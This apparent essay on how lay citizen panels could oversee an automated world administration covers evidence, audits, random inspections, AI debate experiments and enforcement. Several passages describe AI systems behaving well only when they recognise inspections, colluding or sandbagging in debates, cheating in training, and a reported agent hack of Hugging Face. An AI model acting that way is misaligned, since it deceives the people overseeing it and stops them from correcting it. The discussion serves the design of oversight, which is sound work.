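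Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, replace Condorcet's assumption with the more realistic one that the facts of the case shape the evidence, and the evidence alone shapes the votes. They call evidence misleading if even an ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to read the evidence correctly but does not improve the evidence, so as the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

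Suppose the administration's dossier on a water cut is misleading one time in five, and each panel member has a 60 percent chance of drawing the same conclusion from it as an ideal observer would. The table compares this panel with one whose members each have separate evidence and a 60 percent chance of being right.

| Members | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, shared dossier |
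|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | 56 percent |
| 11 | 75 percent | 65 percent |
| 101 | 98 percent | 79 percent |
| 501 | over 99.99 percent | 80 percent |

Going from 101 members to 501 would add roughly one percentage point. A panel of ten million would do no better.

Unanimity is no more reassuring. If outsiders initially think a cut is 30 percent likely to be lawful and the dossier misleads equally often in either direction, a unanimous vote to uphold the cut, even by a huge panel, should leave them only 63 percent confident that it was lawful. If the law required 95 percent confidence, no vote on that dossier could meet the standard. Dietrich and List illustrate the reason with an observer who knows the truth and learns that the first ten jurors got it wrong. The observer should expect the eleventh to get it wrong too, because the evidence is probably at fault.

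According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sharing sources gives each member a broader basis for judgement, so a diverse group has more to gain from deliberation. But a panel drawn from the whole world would know very little about one river. Its members could correct each other's misreadings of the dossier, but few would have seen the canal.

Better evidence would improve the panel's accuracy more than extra seats would. Three dossiers that each mislead one time in five, with independent errors, would raise the ceiling on accuracy from 80 percent to about 90 if the panel followed the conclusion most of them supported. Five would raise it to 94. These gains depend on the dossiers having separate sources. If half of the misleading cases came from faulty river gauges that every dossier relied on, the panel's accuracy could not exceed 90 percent, however many dossiers it received.

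### What officials alone know

Governments run by people have the same problem on a smaller scale. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen modelled a government bureau that wants the largest possible budget and alone knows what its services cost. As Miller and Moe explain in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), the legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of service, and the bureau picks the level that brings in the most money, provided the money covers its costs. If the money only just covers them, the bureau supplies twice the output that would be best for society, and the legislature gains nothing. If money is left over, the bureau can waste it, for example on unnecessary staff. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) notes that the bureau also has a reason not to disclose such a surplus, because revealing its true costs could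 undercut its next request for funds.

Niskanen's followers wanted several suppliers to compete, but Miller and Moe doubt that this would necessarily help. They find it odd that the legislature in Niskanen's model tells the bureau its preferences and lets the bureau choose, and they argue that how the legislature conducts oversight matters more than competition. A panel could easily make the same mistake of revealing its preferences. If it announced that it would restore the basin's water unless this eliminated more than 4,000 factory jobs, the administration would know what number its forecast had to exceed to prevent the restoration. The panel should get the forecast before deciding how many job losses it would accept.

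The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways in which the US Congress could keep track of officials. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the examples of reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch officials and report problems. Fire-alarm oversight uses far fewer of Congress's resources, because other people do the watching.

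### Complaints, whistleblowers and rival sources

A system of alarms depends on who is able and willing to raise one. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) compares clients of a public agency with students, who complain about unexpectedly low grades but never about unexpectedly high ones. Likewise, farmers would protest if they lost water, but factories would not report receiving too much.

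Frequent complaints carry little information. If residents contested every unlawful cut and 90 percent of lawful ones, a complaint would lower the chance that a cut was lawful by only two points, from 30 percent to 28. Cameron and Gordon cite research on courts in which judges who raise the alarm too often end up ignored. Their own analysis of elections suggests that an opponent's warnings can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort, because the official otherwise dismisses them as fake.

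Alarms can also distort decisions. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that external monitoring makes officials worry too much about being investigated. An AI system that lost authority whenever a complaint led to an inquiry might learn to satisfy the groups that complained most, even when the law favoured somebody else.

Whistleblowers know more than other complainants, but automation would leave fewer of them. Suppose each person who knows of an unlawful cut has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. If 200 officials know, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will report it. If the work needs only five people, that chance falls to 10 percent. The administration could also identify a leaker much more easily among five people than among 200.

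A constitution could reserve certain jobs for people, such as reading gauges and opening canal gates. These workers would see where the water went, although not why the AI systems sent it there. They would need a way to report outside the administration's network, and the panel would have to guarantee their pay and housing if the administration retaliated. The administration could also run AI systems that report on one another. These systems would have no livelihood to lose, but whoever controlled their training could teach them not to report.

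Rival sources of evidence don't depend on anyone inside the administration. Farmers can install their own gauges, universities can study satellite images, and a downstream region can measure the water that reaches it. Bagg's opposing advocates would present this evidence at the hearing. In the second part of Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing participants revealed information one after the other. Together they revealed more than a single participant did, and the first relied less on unreliable tests.

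How much a rival helps depends on the strength of its evidence. Suppose the residents can expose half of the unlawful cuts that the administration's audit clears, without ever mistaking a lawful cut for an unlawful one. The panel would then uphold 15 unlawful cuts instead of 30. But an administration that knew this in advance could relax its audit to clear 60 unlawful cuts. The residents would expose 30 of those and the panel would uphold the other 30, so it would be right no more often than before. To make a lasting difference, the residents would have to expose more than four-sevenths of the unlawful cuts, or use tests that the administration could not anticipate.

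*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable evidence costs money, adding another source can leave the decision-maker worse off. Under some conditions, each source discloses less when it expects the others to disclose more. If hiding or falsifying evidence costs money instead, each source discloses more when it expects the others to do so. A panel should therefore pay for residents' measurements and impose heavy penalties for hiding evidence.

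Some of this independence would be an illusion. If farmers, universities and the downstream region all used the same AI model to interpret their data, a flaw in it could mislead them all. They could also lose independence if the administration provided all their funding, because a university that wanted its grant renewed might not study the basin. Raw measurements are safer than interpretations because different people can reanalyse them with different tools.

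### Records that the panel can demand and trust

A panel with the power to compel records can choose its own checks. In the basin's case, it could demand the delivery records for every canal to detect favouritism that an audit of the cut's size would miss. But it would first have to know which records existed. The administration should therefore have to publish a catalogue of its records and, for each decision, record the data it used and the alternatives it considered.

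A power to demand records also needs a penalty for refusal. The panel could presume that a missing record would have counted against the administration. An administration that had acted lawfully would then have a reason to produce the record, so a refusal would usually suggest that it had something to hide. The presumption works only if the panel can tell that a record is missing, and it would be unfair if the record had been destroyed by accident, such as in a fire. Alternatively, the decision under review could lapse if the administration missed a deadline for producing the record, which would penalize refusal without a finding of guilt.

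The administration could also give the panel more than it can read. If it delivered ten million pages, 101 members dividing them up and reading eight hours a day would need more than a year, at two minutes a page. They would have to use an AI system to search the files. If the administration supplied that system, it would again be choosing what the panel saw. Random sampling would help here too, with people reading some of the pages that the system had marked irrelevant.

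Cryptographic fingerprints, the short codes that can protect a lottery from tampering, would make it hard to rewrite the files unnoticed. Every day the administration would publish a fingerprint of its new records combined with the previous day's fingerprint. Altering an old record would change every later fingerprint, so they would no longer match the copies that newspapers, cities and private citizens had saved. Keeping these copies takes little money and no AI system. If each record also had its own fingerprint, the panel could check that a document from an anonymous whistleblower was genuine.

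The fingerprints would not show that an entry was true when the administration made it. If a gauge had read 10 percent too low since it was installed, they would preserve the error. They also could not restore a deleted record, so somebody outside the administration would have to keep full copies. Regional archives with their own buildings, power supply and staff might do this.

### Random inspection

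Inspections chosen by lot are a form of patrol and do not depend on complaints. They would quickly expose the misleading audit in the water example. If half of the cuts it clears are unlawful, the chance that ten cleared cuts drawn at random are all lawful is about 1 in 1,000. Inspectors would have to investigate those ten cases from the beginning, taking their own measurements and interviewing people in the basin.

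Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows exactly how the investigation works and how often it errs. A real panel might think an audit far more accurate than it is. If it wrongly believed the audit to be perfect, the administration could clear all 100 cuts and the panel would uphold every one. These random inspections would give the panel an estimate of the error rate, which would at least put it in the position of the well-informed judge.

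Surprise inspections are harder under a world administration. If it booked the inspectors' travel, it would know in advance where they were going, and an AI system that could recognise an inspection might behave better during it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by concentrating on past decisions, for which the administration had already committed to a set of records, and on physical traces such as crops that had failed for lack of water.

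The administration could weaken inspections by paying for fewer of them, without interfering in any. In the earlier example of a random audit, checking 20 decisions instead of 200 would lower the chance of catching an unlawful one from 87 percent to 18 percent. A fixed budget would not prevent this if the administration set the prices of transport and laboratory work. It would be safer for the constitution to fix the number of inspections and the standard each must meet.

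### Outside evaluators

A lay panel could not examine the AI systems itself, so it would need specialists to do so. AI companies have started to give such people access. Landemore and Tang report that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems, similar to what its employees have, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge within hours.

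Earlier that year, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what serious audits of AI companies would require. Auditors would have secure access to staff, internal decisions, training processes, the inner workings of models and records of how the company allocates computing power. They would cover the whole organisation, including AI systems it uses only internally. They would also define their own measures instead of confirming those the company had selected, which would deprive the company of the prosecutor's advantage.

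Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company they are auditing tells them. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2 requires more access and less reliance on the company's statements, and Brundage and colleagues make it their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only at Level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A panel overseeing a world administration would need Level 4, because no regulator, court or rival outside the administration could catch what the auditors missed.

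An inquiry can have extensive access and still leave out important questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an independent inquiry after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board through which the agents had communicated. But the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI's own analysis found increasing rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues that dangerous tendencies may appear partway through training and disappear from view before the final version, so an evaluator who could examine only the finished system might never see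 them.

A panel should therefore set the scope of an evaluation itself and let the evaluators widen it as they go. The evaluators would also have to return often. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. If the administration updated its water model the day after an audit, the panel should no longer rely on the old clearance.

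One recent trial shows how evaluators can keep their questions secret. MINT Research reports that in 2026 AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested one of Google's models inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. Google could not see the questions, so it could not prepare the model for them, and AVERI could not copy the model. But some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the report that the enclave was secure. Evaluators would have to trust a world administration in the same way if it owned the data centres. AVERI also gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a score, whereas evaluators working for a panel would have to report to the panel.

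Somebody also has to pay the evaluators. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028, but an auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Brundage has suggested that the industry pool its money, or that companies pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Neither idea would be easy to apply to a world administration, which has no competitors to pool money with. Every audit of government would also concern the same client, so an auditor who offended it could not replace the lost work elsewhere. The panel would have to choose evaluators itself, perhaps by lot from a list of qualified groups, and pay them, like the residents' advocates, from protected revenue.

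Evaluators will need AI tools too, because the systems under review produce far more material than people can read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive for auditors to see directly. If the administration ran the summarising system, the evaluators would again be reading a dossier it had prepared. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That may be harmless while an evaluator can switch to a competitor's model. If a single administration controlled most of the world's computing power, threatening to withdraw the tools could be as effective as threatening to cut funding.

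Evaluators could keep a weaker AI system on their own hardware and test it with planted cases. If they mixed 100 invented unlawful cuts into a set of real files and the system flagged 90, they could estimate how much it misses without taking the administration's word for anything. But the invented cases would contain only the kinds of wrongdoing the evaluators had thought of, and a more capable administration might find others.

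## Whether lay people can judge systems more capable than themselves

Suppose the panel in the farming basin's case gets everything it asks for, including the river records, the forecasts and an honest account of how the AI systems arrived at a 20 percent cut. Its members still have to decide whether the cut was lawful, and they may not understand the account. If they can't tell good decisions from bad ones, they can only approve whatever the administration does or obstruct it at random.

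### What theories of government take for granted

Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, as Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). Rost calls this assumption cognitive comparability and thinks nobody has examined it because it has always held. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, required that citizens be able to follow the reasons for the use of political power. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if they can effectively contest the power others have over them, so they must be able to recognise when someone is using it arbitrarily.

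Rost draws six tests from such theories and from research on AI safety, and applies them to a superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. In this scenario, human governments keep all other powers and can suspend or dissolve the system, and the system at least tries to do its job. It still fails four of the six tests.

| Test | What it asks | Result |
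|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails; better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails; better design might help |
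| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

An automated world administration would be a much harder case, and Rost explicitly excludes world government from the analysis. The remedies for the two design failures are an independent body that stops the system from taking over ever more tasks, and several AI systems that check one another. Both would be difficult to apply to a world administration.

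The argument that legitimacy fails depends on distinguishing opacity from incomprehensibility. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending, is opaque because its developer kept its workings secret. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in sentencing in 2016, it required warnings to judges about the program's limits but could not force the developer to explain it. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it would not make a system comprehensible if its reasoning involved steps that no human mind can follow. Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible in this way, because it would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways people understand.

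Such a system also fails Pettit's test, even if it behaves perfectly, because it could interfere in people's lives at will and they could not effectively stop it. This power comes from the gap in ability, which would survive any reorganisation, so the usual reform of changing the institution that holds the power would not remove it.

Rost also argues that checks which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint somebody else. If a system were far more capable than its overseers, each of these checks would depend on their ability to evaluate what the system does. Another hearing or report would therefore give a panel less protection than it seems to.

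One objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a system defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between existing institutions, but not that any superintelligent system could have passed. Rost's more convincing reply is that each failure could be a fault in the system or a limit of the theory, and the analysis at least makes clear which assumption is at stake.

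### Juries that judge experts

An obvious reply to Rost is that lay people routinely judge experts. Jurors decide whether a surgeon was negligent, although none of them could have performed the operation.

Juries can judge a surgeon's work partly because other surgeons testify. An opposing expert can follow the defendant's reasoning, find the mistake and explain it in ordinary language, so the jurors don't need that expertise themselves. If the administration's reasoning were beyond everyone, no human expert could do this for a citizen panel. The witness would have to be another AI system, and the panel members would have to decide which of two systems more capable than themselves to believe.

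Jurors also avoid much of the technical argument. They may not need to understand surgery to see that the surgeon operated on the wrong leg, skipped a compulsory scan or ignored the patient's wishes. A panel could likewise judge an administration by its reasons, results, procedure or values, and its members would need very different abilities for each.

To judge the administration's reasons for a 20 percent water cut, a panel must decide whether the forecasts and calculations justify a cut of that size. This requires ability close to the administration's own, or help from someone who has it.

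An administration's results are easier to see than its reasoning. In Rost's view, the best route to legitimacy comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People could then judge the administration by its track record without understanding how it made its decisions. But they would need to know what would have happened otherwise, and the administration could influence the measures they used. For example, it might prevent water shortages by draining groundwater that nobody was measuring.

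Luck also makes a short record hard to judge. Suppose a well-run basin has a serious water shortage one year in ten and a badly run basin has one every five years on average. A panel that condemned any administration with two or more shortages in ten years would condemn the good one 26 percent of the time and clear the bad one 38 percent of the time. With records from 100 basins, the panel could tell good management from bad almost perfectly, as long as the basins' droughts were unrelated. A world administration would manage plenty of basins, but the panel would have no other government to compare it with. The panel could create a comparison by choosing some basins at random and letting local authorities or a rival AI system run them.

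Checking whether the administration followed procedure mostly takes patience and good records. Panel members can find out whether it consulted residents, applied the published rules and considered alternatives. A missing step is good evidence of a violation, but a complete file proves little, because a capable system could go through every step after it had already decided.

The administration's greater ability gives it no special authority on questions of value. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone who knows more is entitled to be the boss. Members can decide for themselves how much farmers should lose to protect factory jobs. But to apply that judgement, they need to know how many jobs are at risk, and that number comes from the administration's forecast.

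### When checking is easier than doing

In mathematics, weak judges can already check work that none of them could have produced. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

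Nobody had to read the whole proof. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checking program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which does not require understanding why the proof works. People still have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, but both jobs take very little work compared with finding the proof.

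This weakens Rost's argument that overseers cannot judge reasoning superior to their own. A system can search in ways nobody understands and still produce a result that a simple program can verify. How much this helps the panel depends on how many of the administration's decisions can come with something similarly easy to verify.

Most claims that a panel would have to judge cannot be settled by formal proof. For example, the claim that a water cut gave the industrial zone a priority that the law forbids has no agreed translation into formal language. A proof about the river basin would also have to start from river measurements and forecasts, so even a valid proof could reach a false conclusion if a gauge was faulty or the forecast rain did not fall.

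Lawmakers could make some decisions easier to check by writing more precise rules. If the law required every user's cut to be proportional to last year's use, anyone could run a short program to compare each delivery with the formula. But precise rules are easier to get around. Suppose the factories used 100 units of water last year and the administration recorded 125. A 20 percent cut would leave them with the 100 units they actually used, and the program would still show that every user had been treated equally.

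### Debates between AI systems

An AI system might help people find flaws in decisions that no program can check. Research on scalable oversight has concentrated on debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the honest side usually wins. Experiments often compare debate with a setup in which the judge questions a single AI adviser, which argues for the wrong answer half the time.

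Early results were promising. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent with one adviser and 60 percent unaided. They also had a tool that marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. In tests with AI judges, verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when single advisers were more persuasive.

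These judges would have understood the text if they had been given it. Debate seems to help less when the judges are less able than the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models in place of human judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. But when they had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. A citizen panel with complete information would be in the same position.

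Later experiments tested people on subjects on which they already held firm or mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, for 448 sessions of each kind. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half to start with a false belief. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the three studies with human judges.

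| Subject | Unaided or beforehand | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories the judges could not read | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| COVID-19 claims | 61 (adviser), 63 (debate) | 60 | 70 |
| Little-known science and technology | 51 (adviser), 41 (debate) | 49 | 58 |

People judged more accurately after a debate in every study, but 58 percent accuracy is not far above the 50 percent they would get by guessing. Votes by small groups did better in Carro and colleagues' experiment, reaching 65 percent when the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence.

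Discussion did not improve accuracy in groups of two to four people who read a debate and then talked for up to ten minutes. They were right 63 percent of the time before talking and 62 percent afterwards. Such a short discussion is a poor test of a citizens' assembly that deliberates for days, but the result supports the Athenian practice of hearing both sides and voting immediately. Adding members would not protect a panel from a misleading debate or a misleading dossier.

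Weak judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers rather than by rejecting right ones. This was true of most mistakes in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 study with AI judges. If people err in the same way, that is another reason to put the burden of proof on the administration.

### Style, order and slanted arguments

A dishonest debater can mislead a judge who responds to style without telling a lie. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a human weakness, by adding jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Across 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that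 side. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary bad arguments may have a smaller effect.

A shift of this size could change the outcome of many cases. Suppose each member of a panel of 101 has a 55 percent chance of siding with the residents after a fair debate, and members decide independently. The residents would win about 84 percent of the time. If slanted arguments lowered each member's chance to 46.4 percent, they would win only 23 percent of the time.

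Warning the members might help a little. Judges who correctly identified the slanted side chose it less often than others did, but only 30 percent identified it. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, against 46 percent for the rest. Those who focused on physical evidence may have been better judges already, so it is unclear whether telling everyone to do so would have the same effect.

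Speaking order mattered even more than slant. People were right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. A panel could easily deal with this by recording the speeches and playing them to half its members in the opposite order.

### How much harder the real task would be

In all these experiments with people, the researchers already knew the right answers, which let them score the judges but also means that humans could answer the questions. The debates were short, with two possible answers, and in Carro and colleagues' study each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words. A world administration might defend a decision that no human expert could assess, using arguments it had refined over millions of earlier cases.

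In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in capability between an overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. They measured strength in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next.

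Even with the best number of links, overseers facing a 400-point gap had low estimated success rates: 9.4 percent in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10 percent in finding sabotaged computer code and 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia. The rate for debate was 51.7 percent, but a judge who guessed would be right 50 percent of the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

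The main debate test had a more encouraging result. Stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But the judges were all AI models, so the estimates do not show how an ordinary person would compare with them.

Oversight that is reliable in any single review can still fail over many reviews. Engels and colleagues calculate how quickly a small risk of permanently losing control builds up over repeated tests. If each review of an upgrade to the administration had a 1 percent chance of missing something irreversible, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall below half after 69 reviews, which is less than six years of monthly reviews.

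### Debaters with a shared interest

Debate assumes that each side wants to beat the other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. The danger is greatest when the verdict affects both systems. Suppose an AI advocate for the residents values winning at 1 point, but a win would lead to new limits on all AI systems, which it values at −3. Winning would leave it 2 points worse off, so it would do better to argue badly. The panel would see a lively exchange, but both sides would in effect be advising it to uphold the cut.

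Even without colluding, two similar systems can share a mistake that neither will challenge. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters, which worked because each followed its instructions to argue one side. Systems that preferred a particular result might not follow such instructions.

The residents could use a system from a different developer, or have people argue their case with AI help. Planted cases could test the residents' advocate, just as they could test an evaluator's AI system, but an advocate that recognised the test could do well in it and then hold back in the real case. Paying advocates for successful challenges would help if they cared about money, but the payment would have to be worth more to them than whatever they would lose if the challenge succeeded.

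### How conversation changes minds

Panel members might also talk to AI systems outside the hearing, and conversation is persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 19 AI models argued about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The conversations averaged nine minutes and changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message written by the same model did. More than a third of one model's effect remained a month later.

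The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or appeals to people's moral values, but it also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

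Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that using every successful technique at once would shift people's agreement by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. A model using them all made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study. Deliberately inventing facts did not make a model more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

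Adapting arguments to the individual added less than one point. This is mildly reassuring if an administration keeps files on panel members, although it would know far more about them than the researchers knew about their participants.

These people heard no opposing side and gave political opinions, not verdicts, but the findings still suggest a useful rule for hearings. The panel could limit the number of factual claims each side makes and require a source for every one. Limiting speaking time, as Athenian courts did with a water clock, may not be enough, because an AI system can make many more claims in that time than a human opponent can check.

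### Accurate decisions or explained ones

If people cannot follow a more capable system's reasoning, they may have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues put that choice to two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each jury had 18 members and met for five days in February 2019. The organisers recruited mostly through a job website and then balanced the juries to match the population, so members were not chosen by lot.

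The jurors compared three imaginary systems. One was less accurate than human experts but explained its decisions fully. Another was as accurate as the experts and gave partial explanations. The third was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanations. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system for each of four uses.

| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
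|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors thought mainly of the lives that accuracy would save. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. In the other cases, many wanted explanations because people could learn from them and could spot and correct bias. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* describes surveys in which people also preferred accuracy to explanation when they had to choose.

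The water cut resembles the criminal justice case more than the medical ones. It takes water from people who may want to contest the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it. The organisers also told the juries how accurate each system was, an advantage that a panel would lack. A panel that gave up explanations in return for accuracy would have to find another way to measure accuracy or rely on the administration's word.

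People in more recent public consultations have also asked for openness. In 2026, California invited every resident to discuss AI policy through its Engaged California programme. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news report based on material from the governor's office, lists the most popular themes as holding companies responsible for harm, limiting the effects of AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for its safe use. One participant wanted companies to open their "black box", and another wanted tests for bias before release. The participants were volunteers, so their priorities may not be those of Californians in general. But they mostly asked for responsibility, rules and tests, which lay people can judge more easily than a system's internal reasoning.

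### Advisers for the panel

A panel will probably want AI advisers of its own, at least to help it understand the files. Relying on a single adviser would be risky even if it came from a trustworthy supplier. Rahman and colleagues had an adviser argue for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, and only 49 percent of them kept their original answer. In some of the tests by Kenton and colleagues, the adviser chose which answer to defend, and the AI judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Earlier research summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that many human judges went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

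The debate experiments show that competing advisers are safer, but more argument does not always help. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people discussed a debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Their final answers were right 57 percent of the time, about the same as those of people who had read a debate and decided alone. An extra round of rebuttal may be more useful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), adding one on mathematical problems nearly made up for using a weaker AI judge.

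The panel might instead let a trusted AI system judge. Rahman and colleagues found that AI models imitating people with different backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. But in Carro and colleagues' study, debate did not consistently help weaker AI judges and sometimes made them less accurate. A chain of trusted systems also works only if every link works. If each of five links were 90 percent reliable, the whole chain would work only 59 percent of the time.

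The panel may have to choose between a capable adviser from the administration, which would be compromised, and an independent one running on the panel's own computers, which might be too weak to find the flaws. Carro and colleagues cite research showing that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising correct answers. An independent adviser would therefore have to be better than the panel's members at this, but it might not have to match the administration if it only had to find one decisive mistake.

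Panel members could measure how much their advisers influence them by recording their verdicts before and after hearing the advice. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of sessions with a single adviser and 9 percent of debates. If a panel included some cases with known answers among the live ones, it could count how often each adviser led members from a right answer to a wrong one and dismiss any adviser that did so too often.

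## Whether the administration would have to obey

Suppose the panel correctly rules that the 20 percent cut broke the law and that the farming basin should get its water back. Someone would still have to open the canal gates, and an automated administration would control most of the machinery for carrying out the ruling.

### From a published finding to a shutdown

A panel's powers could range from publishing its findings to shutting the administration down. The table lists six powers in order of severity.

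| Power | What it would mean for the basin | Who must act for it to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a finding | The panel announces that the cut was unlawful | Journalists and the public, by putting pressure on the administration |
| Compel a reply | The administration has to answer by a deadline | The administration, and someone who can penalise silence |
| Refer to a court | Judges decide whether to cancel the cut | Judges, and whoever enforces their rulings |
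| Suspend a decision | Water flows as before while the case continues | The workers or systems that operate the canal gates |
| Remove or replace a system | A different system manages the river | Engineers who can cut off the old system, and a supplier of the new one |
| Shut the administration down | AI systems stop making decisions everywhere | People who control the power supply or access codes, and others who can keep vital services running |

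A panel's more severe powers may be less dependable than its milder ones. Its findings can reach the public as long as the press is free, but a shutdown order is useless if the systems that receive it can ignore it. Referring a case to a court adds little if the administration's own AI systems are the judges.

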